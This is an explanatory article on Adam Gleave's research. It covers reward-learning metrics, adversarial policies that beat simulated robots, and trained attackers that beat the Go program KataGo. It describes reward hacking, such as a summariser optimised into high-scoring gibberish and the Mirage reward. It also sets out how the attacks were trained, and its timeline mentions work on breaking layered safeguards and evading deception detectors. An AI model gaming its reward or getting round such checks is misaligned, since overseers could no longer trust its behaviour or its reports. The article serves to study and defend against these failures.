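# Adam Gleave's move from reward learning to the exploitability of superhuman AI

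## Reward learning: measuring whether an AI has learned the right goal

Adam Gleave is a machine-learning researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Stuart Russell. In his early papers, he studied how a machine can learn what people want and how to check that it has. His best-known papers show that strong AI systems, including Go programs far better than any human, lose to opponents trained to exploit them. He came to argue that exploitable AI undermines many plans for making AI safe, and his argument relies heavily on these experiments.

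### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to that transition. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the discounted sum of all rewards. Discounting multiplies the reward by another factor of γ, a number slightly below 1, at each later step.

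In a board game, a programmer can write the reward function in a line: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss. Nobody can do this for most tasks. Gleave's dissertation, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), gives the example of building a beautiful waterfall in Minecraft and taking a scenic picture of it. Reward learning instead infers the reward function from people's demonstrations or judgements. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which a demonstrator's behaviour would be the best possible. Other methods ask a person which of two clips of behaviour is better, and a neural network that learns to predict such judgements is called a reward model. The research agenda *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning a reward function from the user in this way and then optimising it with reinforcement learning. When this approach uses human judgements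 of a model's output, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it to turn language models into assistants. Imitation learning skips the reward function and copies the demonstrator's actions.

Gleave's work on exploitability uses two more terms. Self-play trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, opened a lecture with the standard illustration, a photograph that an image classifier labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding a faint pattern computed from the classifier's gradients changes the label to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person can barely see the difference.

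### The EPIC distance

By 2019 researchers had several ways to learn a reward function but no good way to tell how close it was to the true one. They usually trained a policy on the learned reward and watched what it did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe the problems with this test in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It takes a lot of computation. When the policy behaves badly, the test can't show whether the fault lies in the reward or in the training. It can also pass a reward that is wrong. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A, then C, then B. The agent behaves correctly as long as it can reach A, but if it can't, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

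Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, compares the two reward functions directly. The difficulty is that functions with very different numbers can express the same goal. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. So does potential shaping, which takes any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path each added Φ cancels against the next one, and what remains over a long run is −Φ of the starting state, which the agent has no influence over. A useful distance should ignore both kinds of change. EPIC does so in three steps:

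1. Canonicalise each reward function, replacing R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. Here S and S′ are states drawn independently at random and A is a random action. If shaping lowered the reward for leaving s, it also lowered the average reward for leaving s, and subtracting that average undoes the effect. The other two terms deal with s′ and with constant shifts.
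2. Choose a coverage distribution, meaning a distribution over transitions, and compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonicalised rewards on it. Correlation is blind to scale.
3. Take √((1 − ρ)/2). The result runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

We can check this by hand in a world with two states, A and B, and a single action. R is 1 for arriving in B and 0 otherwise. R′ is 2R plus shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 3, and every distribution is uniform. The average of R is ½ from either state, so canonicalising adds γ/2 − ½ − γ/2 = −½ to R. The values below use γ = 0.9.

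| Move | R | R′ | R canonicalised | R′ canonicalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −½ | −1 |
| A to B | 1 | 4.7 | ½ | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | −3 | −½ | −1 |
| B to B | 1 | 1.7 | ½ | 1 |

The last column is exactly twice the one before it, so ρ = 1 and the distance is 0. Correlating the raw columns instead would give ρ of about 0.84 and a spurious distance of 0.28. Comparing R with −R gives ρ = −1 and a distance of 1.

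The paper's main theorem bounds regret, which is the return, measured by reward R₁, that an agent loses by following the best policy for R₂. Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most 16K‖R₁‖₂/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where ‖R₁‖₂ measures the size of the rewards. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount γ below 1. It also assumes a constant K such that, at any time step, the probability that either best policy makes a given transition is at most K times that transition's coverage probability. The coverage distribution must therefore include every transition the two best policies would make. Under these assumptions, the bound holds however the environment moves from state to state, so it extends to environments that nobody has tested. A second version handles continuous spaces under a smoothness assumption.

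The bound is loose, though. Uniform coverage guarantees only that K is no more than the number of states squared times the number of actions. For the toy world above, that is 4, which makes the multiplier 640 before accounting for the size of the rewards, while the highest possible return is 10. The theorem is probably best read as a statement about the limit, where regret goes to zero as the distance does.

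The main experiment tested whether a reward model's EPIC distance from the true reward predicts the behaviour of policies trained on it. The task was to move a point round a wall to a goal in a simulated maze. The team trained four reward models on synthetic feedback from the true reward and measured each one's EPIC distance from it. They then trained new policies on each model and scored them by the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Two of the four models came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy against each other. The team also built a fifth reward, "Mirage", by hand to break the method.

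| Reward | Distance (random coverage) | Distance (mixed coverage) | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
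| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separates the two usable rewards, from the regression and preference models, from the two unusable ones, from AIRL, even in a maze that wasn't used to measure it. The data can't support a finer ranking, since in the new maze the preference model did better than both the true reward and the regression model, which was closer to the true reward. The AIRL results also show that the old test can mislead. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as good as an expert's, yet the rewards could not train a new policy.

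The Mirage row matters most for Gleave's later work. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Random exploration seldom reaches that spot, so Mirage looks better than any of the learned models under random coverage, but a policy trained on it gets a return of −30.4. Mixing random with expert behaviour widens the coverage and exposes the flaw, but someone has to think of the right mixture. Because EPIC averages over a distribution, it can give little weight to rare errors that an optimiser would exploit.

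### Objections to EPIC

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues raised the first objection in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). EPIC's canonicalisation step pairs states at random, so EPIC has to evaluate a learned reward on transitions unlike any in the reward's training data, where the output may be meaningless. Gleave's team had chosen this deliberately, because transitions that are impossible in training may be possible in deployment. The objection still matters for neural networks, which are least reliable on such inputs.

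Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, including Gleave, made a deeper criticism in *STARC* (2023), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024. They prove that EPIC is not "sound", meaning that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst available policies, which is the comparison a user would care about.

A small example shows how this can happen. An agent has two buttons, left and right, and a fair coin decides which of two states comes next, whatever the agent presses. Reward R₁ gives +100 in one state and −100 in the other, plus 1 for pressing left. R₂ is identical except that the extra 1 is for pressing right. The agent controls only the button, so the best policy for R₂ is the worst for R₁. Yet with uniform distributions the two rewards correlate at 0.99995, and their EPIC distance is 0.005. The 2020 theorem still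 holds, but only because the 100s increase ‖R₁‖₂ and therefore the regret the theorem permits.

STARC metrics fix this by averaging each reward over the states that can follow an action, which removes the effect of chance before the rewards are compared. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and that any other measure with both properties must agree with theirs up to constant factors. On 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, and the comparable STARC metric's was 0.856.

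However, STARC needs samples from the environment, whereas EPIC was meant to work without knowing it. Gleave and colleagues had noted in 2020 that no distance can set a lower limit on regret across arbitrary environments, because in some of them every policy earns the same reward. The two measures therefore serve partly different purposes. STARC can also be inaccurate in practice. In a simulated robot-arm task, sampling noise led to an estimate of 0.90 for a true distance of 0, though the rewards were still ranked correctly. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still builds on EPIC.

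### Looking inside a learned reward

Both measures have a more basic limit: they need a true reward to compare with. Outside benchmarks there is none, which is why researchers learn a reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) instead examined the learned function itself. They fitted their networks directly to true rewards, an easier task than learning from noisy human judgements, but the networks still learned strange things.

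In one task, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for reaching and covering a goal block, which sits in one of two corners. A saliency map, which shows the parts of the input that most affect a network's output, suggested that the network used only the picture from after the move and ignored the one from before it. That cannot be the true rule, which depends on where the goal was in the earlier picture. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible anywhere and 1 otherwise, which works because the agent hides the goal when standing on it. They tested this by editing the images. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal, close to 0 when they added a second goal, even with the agent standing on the first, and well below 0 when there were several goals at once.

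In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied most consistently on the score display. The displayed score changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the network only had to detect that some pixels had changed. In Breakout, the display lags by one step, and the network responded to the ball instead.

Agents trained on such rewards can still perform fairly well. On a version of the grid with two goals, agents trained on the faulty reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. In Seaquest with the score display removed, agents trained on the score-reading reward scored 540 points, 58% of the 934 scored by agents trained on the true reward. In Breakout, the learned reward responded to the right thing and barely changed when the display was removed, yet agents trained on it scored only 90 points against 259, or 35%. Knowing what a reward function responds to therefore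 did not tell the researchers how well an agent trained on it would perform. They attributed this to their tools, which treat every change in the reward function's output as equally important, even though some large changes leave the best policy the same and some small ones change it. They suggested EPIC as a starting point for addressing this. Jenner and Gleave (2022) pursued the idea in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. They looked for the simplest of all the reward functions equivalent to a learned one, and plotted it. The plots were often much easier to understand.

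### The imitation library

This work depends on sound implementations of the learning algorithms being tested. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source library that provides seven of them through one interface. Three do inverse reinforcement learning (IRL): maximum causal entropy IRL, AIRL, and a simple baseline that uses density estimation. Three learn to imitate a demonstrator: behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions directly; DAgger, which collects more examples from the demonstrator; and GAIL, which trains a policy to fool a network trained to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The seventh learns a reward from preference comparisons.

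Small details of implementation can change how well these algorithms perform, so a researcher who compares a new method with a carelessly coded version of an existing one may report progress that isn't real. Most earlier code covered only one or two algorithms, and much of it had not been maintained for years. The library's developers tested four of the algorithms (behavioural cloning, DAgger, GAIL and AIRL) on five simulated robots and published all the results, including the failures. AIRL scored −110 on the four-legged "Ant", compared with 2,408 for an expert, although its inventors had reported good results on a modified version of that robot.

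The code is older than the paper, which dates from autumn 2022. Steven Wang wrote most of the original version in TensorFlow, and Scott Emmons led the move to PyTorch. By 2021 Stable Baselines3, a popular reinforcement-learning library, had dropped its own imitation algorithms in favour of this library's. Gleave managed the project and reviewed code but, according to the paper, wrote only a minor part of it.

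### Two lines of work at once

The dates do not fit a story in which Gleave finished with reward learning and then took up adversaries. Gleave's curriculum vitae, FAR.AI's profile *Adam Gleave* and the bibliography ML Anthology's *Gleave, Adam* together give this order:

- 2017: begins his PhD after most of a year at a quantitative hedge fund.
- 2018: three workshop papers on inverse reinforcement learning and reward design.
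- May to October 2019: an internship at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with Jan Leike, which leads to EPIC. In June, during the internship, he gives a talk in Oxford on adversarial policies.
- 2020: *Adversarial Policies*, on beating trained agents by confusing them, appears at ICLR. The EPIC paper follows in June and *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* in December.
- January to May 2021: a second DeepMind internship, with Geoffrey Irving, on uncertainty in reward models for language.
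- January 2022: FAR.AI begins.
- March 2022: the preprocessing paper with Jenner, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, on what various kinds of data can and cannot reveal about a reward.
- Autumn 2022: the dissertation, the *imitation* paper, and the first version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022).
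- March 2023: the post *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, which argues that exploitability will break many alignment proposals, reward models included.
- July 2023: a post on the Go attack, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*.
- September 2023: STARC. In December, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*.
- June 2024: *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* In July, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*.
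- June 2025: *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, which returns to learning from preferences. In July, *STACK*, on breaking layered safeguards.
- 2026: *The Obfuscation Atlas* in February, on models that learn to evade deception detectors, and in June a follow-up on lie detectors in preference learning.

Gleave's work on reward learning and exploitability overlapped from 2019, and he kept publishing papers on rewards for years afterwards, though the balance shifted. He thanks Leike in his dissertation for encouraging him to continue with reward evaluation "even after a series of disappointing results", and calls the adversarial policies "by far my best-known work".

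Gleave connects the two lines of work by arguing that trustworthy machine learning has two necessary conditions. An agent's objective must match what its principal wants, and the agent must pursue that objective reliably across a wide range of situations. The first half of the dissertation covers rewards and the second half robustness. He wrote this account after doing most of the work, and it may make the research seem more orderly than it was. But his argument for the first condition already involves the second. He writes that optimisers are excellent at finding edge cases in objectives, and gives the example of a language model trained to summarise articles. When it was optimised hard enough against a learned reward, it produced gibberish that scored well, and its developers fixed this by keeping the model close to where it had started. This is the Mirage problem again, this time in a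 reward model fitted to real human judgements.

For the second condition, Gleave starts from adversarial examples. Earlier researchers had fooled game-playing agents by altering the images they received, but an attacker can rarely change what another agent observes directly. Gleave asked whether an attacker could fool an agent just by behaving in particular strange ways in an environment they share.

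## Adversarial Policies, 2019: beating trained agents by confusing them

Earlier attacks on game-playing agents worked much like the panda example. For *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Sandy Huang and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games with three learning algorithms, then added small perturbations to the images the agents received. Agents trained with each algorithm were vulnerable. In Pong, a single altered pixel could reliably make an agent lose, according to MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (2020). Gleave told the magazine he was "a bit skeptical" that such attacks were a real threat. He told Daniel Filan in a December 2020 interview for the AXRP podcast that an attacker who can already add noise to a robot's sensors has much easier ways to break it.

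*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gave the attacker much less power. The attacker controls one body in a simulated world, the victim controls another, and the attacker can change what the victim observes only by moving. The simulator stops limbs from passing through each other and limits how far joints bend. The paper compares this to traffic, where a driver can affect what a self-driving car's camera picks up but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. The attacker can play against the victim any number of times but can't access the victim's network weights. The victim doesn't learn during the attack.

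### The attack

Fixing the victim's policy turns a two-player game into a one-player problem. Normally the next state depends on both players' actions, so the transition function is T(s, a_α, a_ν), where α is the adversary and ν the victim. If the victim's policy π_ν is fixed, the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment. The transition function becomes T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s), and any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the adversary.

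The victims came from OpenAI, where Bansal and colleagues had trained simulated robots by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps and released the networks. Gleave wanted to attack someone else's agents so that no one could blame the result on his team's training. Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. The adversary started from random weights and trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3% of the victim's training. Its only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie. Gleave had thought this would never work against a skilled victim, and he credits his co-author Michael Dennis with being stubborn enough to keep trying.

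In a later slide deck, also titled *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues give these win rates against one victim in each game:

| Game | Victim | Attacker | Normal opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner trying to cross a line | Blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | Penalty kicker | Goalkeeper | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | Wrestler | Wrestler | 71% | 63% |

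The goalkeeper that won 93% of its games fell over and wriggled on the ground with its limbs contorted, never blocking the ball, and the kicker failed to shoot or fell over as well. The adversarial blocker also stayed on the ground, and the runner collapsed without being touched. In sumo a player that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three wrestlers fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best normal opponents did. In OpenAI's version of sumo, a game was a tie if a player fell before its opponent touched it, but the team had changed the rules to count that as a loss.

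The results vary more than the videos suggest. The kicker already lost 80% of its games to a normal goalkeeper, so the adversary had little room to improve. The big effect is in You Shall Not Pass, where OpenAI had released only one runner. An independent replication, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reports somewhat weaker attacks. Its adversaries won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass, 81% in Kick and Defend, and 70%, 12% and 36% against the three sumo wrestlers. Other researchers can therefore reproduce the attack, but how well it works depends a lot on the victim.

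### Why the victims fail

An adversary that never touches its victim presumably wins through what the victim observes. To test this, the team blindfolded the runner in You Shall Not Pass by replacing the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting value, without changing the runner's network. A normal blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78% against the blindfolded runner, but the blindfolded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary.

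Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games, but the replication team found the benefit only in You Shall Not Pass. They attribute the difference to a detail of the code. In the other games, the victim observes its opponent's position relative to its own, so freezing that value makes the opponent appear to follow the victim around. The original team apparently updated the value as the victim moved, which makes the opponent appear to stand still. If so, the original method seems a fairer way to blind the victim, because an opponent that copies its every movement is itself a strange thing to observe. The replication team disagrees and considers the updating implausible for an attack on a black box.

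Another possibility is that anything unfamiliar would have confused the victims, so the team tried opponents that moved at random or lay limp. These won less than 1% of the time in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. They won 30% to 50% of the time in Kick and Defend, but the adversary did far better. The victims could also cope with other disturbances. One of them had stayed upright when OpenAI pushed it with random forces.

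The team then fitted a statistical model to the activations of the victims' networks (the values that their internal units take) during games against one normal opponent, and measured how probable the activations were against other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activations. But the random opponent's were only slightly more probable, and that opponent almost never won outside Kick and Defend, so unusual activations can't fully explain the adversary's wins. Gleave told Filan that nobody understood the effect well, but his best guess was that self-play teaches a victim to rely on cues that are useful but fragile. For example, a kicker might learn to step away from the side a goalkeeper is facing, and a goalkeeper that exaggerates this cue enough could make the kicker overadjust and lose its balance.

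The comparison of body types tested whether an attacker does better when it controls more of what the victim observes. In sumo between four-legged "ants", the opponent's position has 15 dimensions, compared with 24 for humanoids, and the adversary won much less often. Gleave conceded that a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, which confounds the comparison.

Czempin and Gleave later ran a cleaner test in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). The standard attack failed in Simple Push, a game about reaching a hidden target. They then let the players send each other tokens that had no effect on the game. A perfect player would ignore the tokens, but the attack succeeded when there were 50 or more possible tokens.

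### Why self-play doesn't prevent it

The attack shows that these victims were not at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing its own. Self-play trains an agent against an opponent that is trying to win, and ideally it reaches such an equilibrium. A victim at equilibrium would lose no more often to a new opponent than to the one it trained with. The adversary's win rate puts a lower limit on how exploitable the victims are.

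Proofs that self-play converges usually assume something like transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The game You Shall Not Pass violates this assumption. The adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the blindfolded runner, and the blindfolded runner beats the adversary. Gleave had expected a penalty shootout to be mostly transitive, since he couldn't hope to beat a professional footballer.

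He also suspected that two agents trained together can share a blind spot that training doesn't correct because neither agent exploits it. There is some evidence for this. When the team started the attack from a normal opponent's network instead of random weights, further training brought no improvement. Self-play had settled into a local equilibrium, where small changes to the opponent's policy didn't help but a completely different policy did.

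### The defences

As a natural defence, the team trained the victim in You Shall Not Pass for another 20 million steps against the adversary that beat it. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against a normal blocker, so they trained another against a random mix of the two. This runner got slightly worse at the ordinary game, and the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%.

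According to Gleave and colleagues, the retrained runner beat the old attacker 89% to 11%. The team then repeated the attack against the retrained runner, and the new attacker won 88% of games. It also won 76% against the original runner.

In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) still saw progress, because the new attacker had to trip the runner instead of just flailing on the ground. That is a fair point, because tripping works on people too. But the runner lost about as often as before, so retraining had changed only how it failed. Gleave suggested repeating the process many times, or training against a wide range of opponents from the start.

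Czempin and Gleave tried the second idea by training a protagonist against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents and training the protagonist. Each agent trained for 25 million steps. They then froze the protagonist and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps.

In Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players shoot beams at each other, an adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform a victim trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outperform one trained against 80 opponents. In Simple Push, training the victim against two opponents made the attack much weaker, and using up to 16 brought no clear further benefit.

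Training with n opponents takes n + 1 times as much computation as self-play. In Laser Tag, the defender used 81 times as much computation, but the attacker needed less than twice as much training to overcome the defense. Adversaries that kept training eventually won on average. Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra computation is often acceptable, since a defender may have far more computing power than an attacker, or may limit how often outsiders can query the system. They left open how many opponents a more complex game would need, but suspected that the number depends more on how many distinct high-level strategies the game has than on its size.

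### Gleave's reasons

Gleave told Filan that he took up this work partly because he was frustrated with how his field tested agents. Papers in control theory, the older mathematical study of steering machines, mostly prove that a system will work in a given setting, while reinforcement-learning researchers trained an agent and checked whether it seemed to behave. He thought OpenAI's team had tested its robots well by the standards of the time but had still missed these failures. Engineers therefore can't rely on imagining the worst cases and need to search for them automatically. He found the existing work on adversarial examples interesting but thought its threat models were unrealistic. He also objected to people reading his paper as only about security, since an agent can run into a bad situation by chance.

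The slides add a reason connected to his work on rewards. A reinforcement-learning algorithm that optimises a reward model is an adversary of that model, much as with the "Mirage" reward that fooled EPIC.

He also preferred problems that exist now and will probably matter later, because other researchers and industry can tell you whether your solution works. He told Filan that research that starts from a design for a safe future AI risked becoming "untethered", though he didn't want everyone to work his way. He accepted that testing can stop people from deploying a bad system, but only delays the problem if the training method reliably produces bad systems.

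Gleave showed the same preference for evidence in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, from August 2019, where he said that proofs and experiments moved him more than heuristic arguments appealing to mathematical intuition. He found the arguments for AI risk good enough to make him work on the problem, but not watertight. He said nobody had a good way to get information about what humans want into an AI system. He also said that AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played Go, StarCraft and Dota 2, were "very much lacking in robustness". That claim went beyond his own evidence, because his team had not attacked any of these systems.

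He gave AI Impacts these odds on how hard AI safety is:

- About 10% that it is as hard as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes, so that any system not designed from mathematical principles is unsafe. In that case, he thought, there was probably nothing to be done.
- 20–30% that researchers will solve it by default unless they are completely careless.
- The remaining 60–70% that safety work might make a difference.

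Asked separately about a world with no dedicated safety movement, he put the chance that advanced AI "poses a significant risk of harm" at 60–70%. He thought safety work might bring that down to 30–40% in the median case and 10–20% in the best case. Yet he also called himself reasonably optimistic that things would work out without a safety community. The two statements are consistent only if seeing a significant risk of harm means much less than expecting the harm to happen.

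Filan questioned the whole approach because advanced AI, if it is far off, may be so different from today's systems that it has different flaws. Gleave called this a legitimate concern and a reason for some people to do more general theory, though he didn't think he was especially suited to that. He hoped that students who learned about surprising failures now would remember them after the algorithms had changed. He also argued that the problem can arise whenever a powerful learner, not just a deep network, trains by self-play and meets only a small part of what could happen. The second reply is stronger because others can test it on better systems. He acknowledged that researchers he respected expected adversarial examples to disappear once image classifiers were really as good as people.

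His own experiments couldn't settle that. The robots were decent kickers, he said, but "not about to win the World Cup", and he wanted to attack something like AlphaGo. He suspected that for a state-of-the-art neural network alone, "the answer is still going to be yes". He expected the attack to become "much harder" if the network was combined with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo uses to look several moves ahead, because the attacker would have to keep fooling the network even after it could see the consequences of a stupid move. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports results against the Go program KataGo. The first attack worked only up to about 8 positions searched per move, but a later one won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

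## KataGo, 2022–2025: a superhuman Go program that stays beatable

KataGo, a Go program far better than any human, let Gleave's team test his 2020 prediction that search would make such attacks much harder.

### How Go and KataGo work

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a group "dead" if it can't escape capture, and they often leave it on the board instead of capturing it.

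Two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones enclose. White gets a bonus, here 6.5 points, for moving second. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, written for computers, skip that step, so one dead stone left inside a player's territory can keep the empty intersections around it from scoring.

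David Wu published KataGo in 2019, and by 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public. It learned by self-play. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each next move, along with an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search builds on these outputs. From the current position the program walks down a tree of possible continuations until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, adds that position and has the network evaluate it. Whenever it is the program's own turn during the walk, it goes to the next position c with the highest value of

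V̄(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V̄(c) is the average evaluation of c and everything searched below it, π(c) is the network's probability for the move that leads to c, and α is a constant. S and S(c) are the numbers of positions searched so far from the current point in the search and from c. On the opponent's turns, the program assumes the opponent will make the move that is worst for the program. After a set number of visits, it favours the move it has explored most.

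The second term directs the search towards moves that the network rates highly or that the program has hardly examined. For a move with a probability of 1%, when S is 1,601, the term is 0.4α if the program has never tried the move and about 0.04α after nine visits. Search can therefore correct a poor initial rating, but it evaluates each new position with the same network. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, the search may not reveal the error until it reaches a position where the damage has already occurred.

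Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's best network of mid-2022 plays like a weak professional without search and passes the best humans at about 128 visits. At 512 visits, they estimate that it is more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked player and would be expected to win about 97 of 100 games.

They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is a contest, so self-play should already have exposed the program to the easy tricks and trained it to resist them. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that real games become more transitive as players improve, which would leave little room for the circular results seen in the robot games. But Michael Dennis had built a board position by hand that Black can always win by following a simple rule, and when KataGo played itself from that position, it lost 40% of games as Black. Although the position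 looks nothing like one from a real game, the result prompted the team to search for weaknesses that an opponent could reach through ordinary moves.

### Training the attacker

As in 2019, the victim stays fixed and its weights stay hidden, but the attacker can now query the victim's network on any position. Training goes as follows:

1. The attacker starts as a small network with random weights, 6 blocks deep where the victim has 40.
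2. It plays whole games against the victim and learns only from its own turns, since it is supposed to exploit the victim and not to imitate it.
3. It chooses each move with a tree search of 600 visits. On its own turns in the tree, it uses a version of the formula above. On the victim's turns, it queries the victim's network and samples a reply from the probabilities that come back.
4. The victim gets stronger in stages. The attacker first meets early KataGo networks, which are public, and moves on to a later one when it wins more than half its games. After it can beat the newest network without search, the victim's visits double from stage to stage.

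A random player loses every game at first, but it can still learn because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point. The shortcut in step 3 treats the victim as if it never searched. The team also built an exact version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, but this multiplies the compute by the victim's number of visits.

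### Winning by a pass

The first attacker trained only against KataGo without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games.

The attacker won by claiming one corner and scattering stones elsewhere that KataGo could easily have captured. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the stray stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory. KataGo lost 247 of 250 sampled games this way and won the other three. After its last move, KataGo's network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one pass away from losing by 86.

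Go players objected that this exploited a scoring rule. In a game between people, the stray stones would have been removed and KataGo would have won. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, that these rules were the most common ones in its training, and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. So KataGo did blunder under the rules it was playing by. The objection is still relevant, because the blunder is weak evidence of how well KataGo reads a fight. The blunder was also easy to fix by letting KataGo search more. When KataGo used 8 visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, or 88% if the attacker used the exact search, which takes more compute. At 32 visits, the attacker could no longer exploit KataGo.

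The team also wrote a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker then lost 1,000 out of 1,000 games. But the rule created a weakness that another attacker learned to exploit by setting up standoffs called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones. Because KataGo was not allowed to pass, it had to move.

### The cyclic attack

Repeating the training against KataGo with the no-passing rule produced a different strategy. In one typical game, the attacker made a small square of four stones at move 20 that looked dead. KataGo's stones gradually joined into a closed loop as they surrounded the square. From move 74, the attacker began to surround the loop from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with moves that, according to the team's Go expert, someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere and lost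 the whole loop. In games like this, KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The strategy also works without the no-passing rule. These are the results against ordinary KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
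| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate is just under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A version trained for about half as long already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

More search does help. In eight of ten positions where an earlier attacker had beaten KataGo at 1,600 visits, 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move. But the attacker adapted as it trained against deeper search. Against KataGo at 10 million visits, its traps became inescapable about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 at lower visits. KataGo still chose a losing move when the team gave it 1 billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million.

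According to Wu, information travels through the network around the loop, and the network doesn't detect when it has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the group as very safe. The team compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. Only one position in each pair contained a closed loop, but the score and best moves were nearly the same in both. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically between them. A few channels in the network's 26th layer responded strongly to the difference, but not when the loop was already broken in both positions. This is good evidence that the loop itself causes the error, though it doesn't show that the network double-counts liberties.

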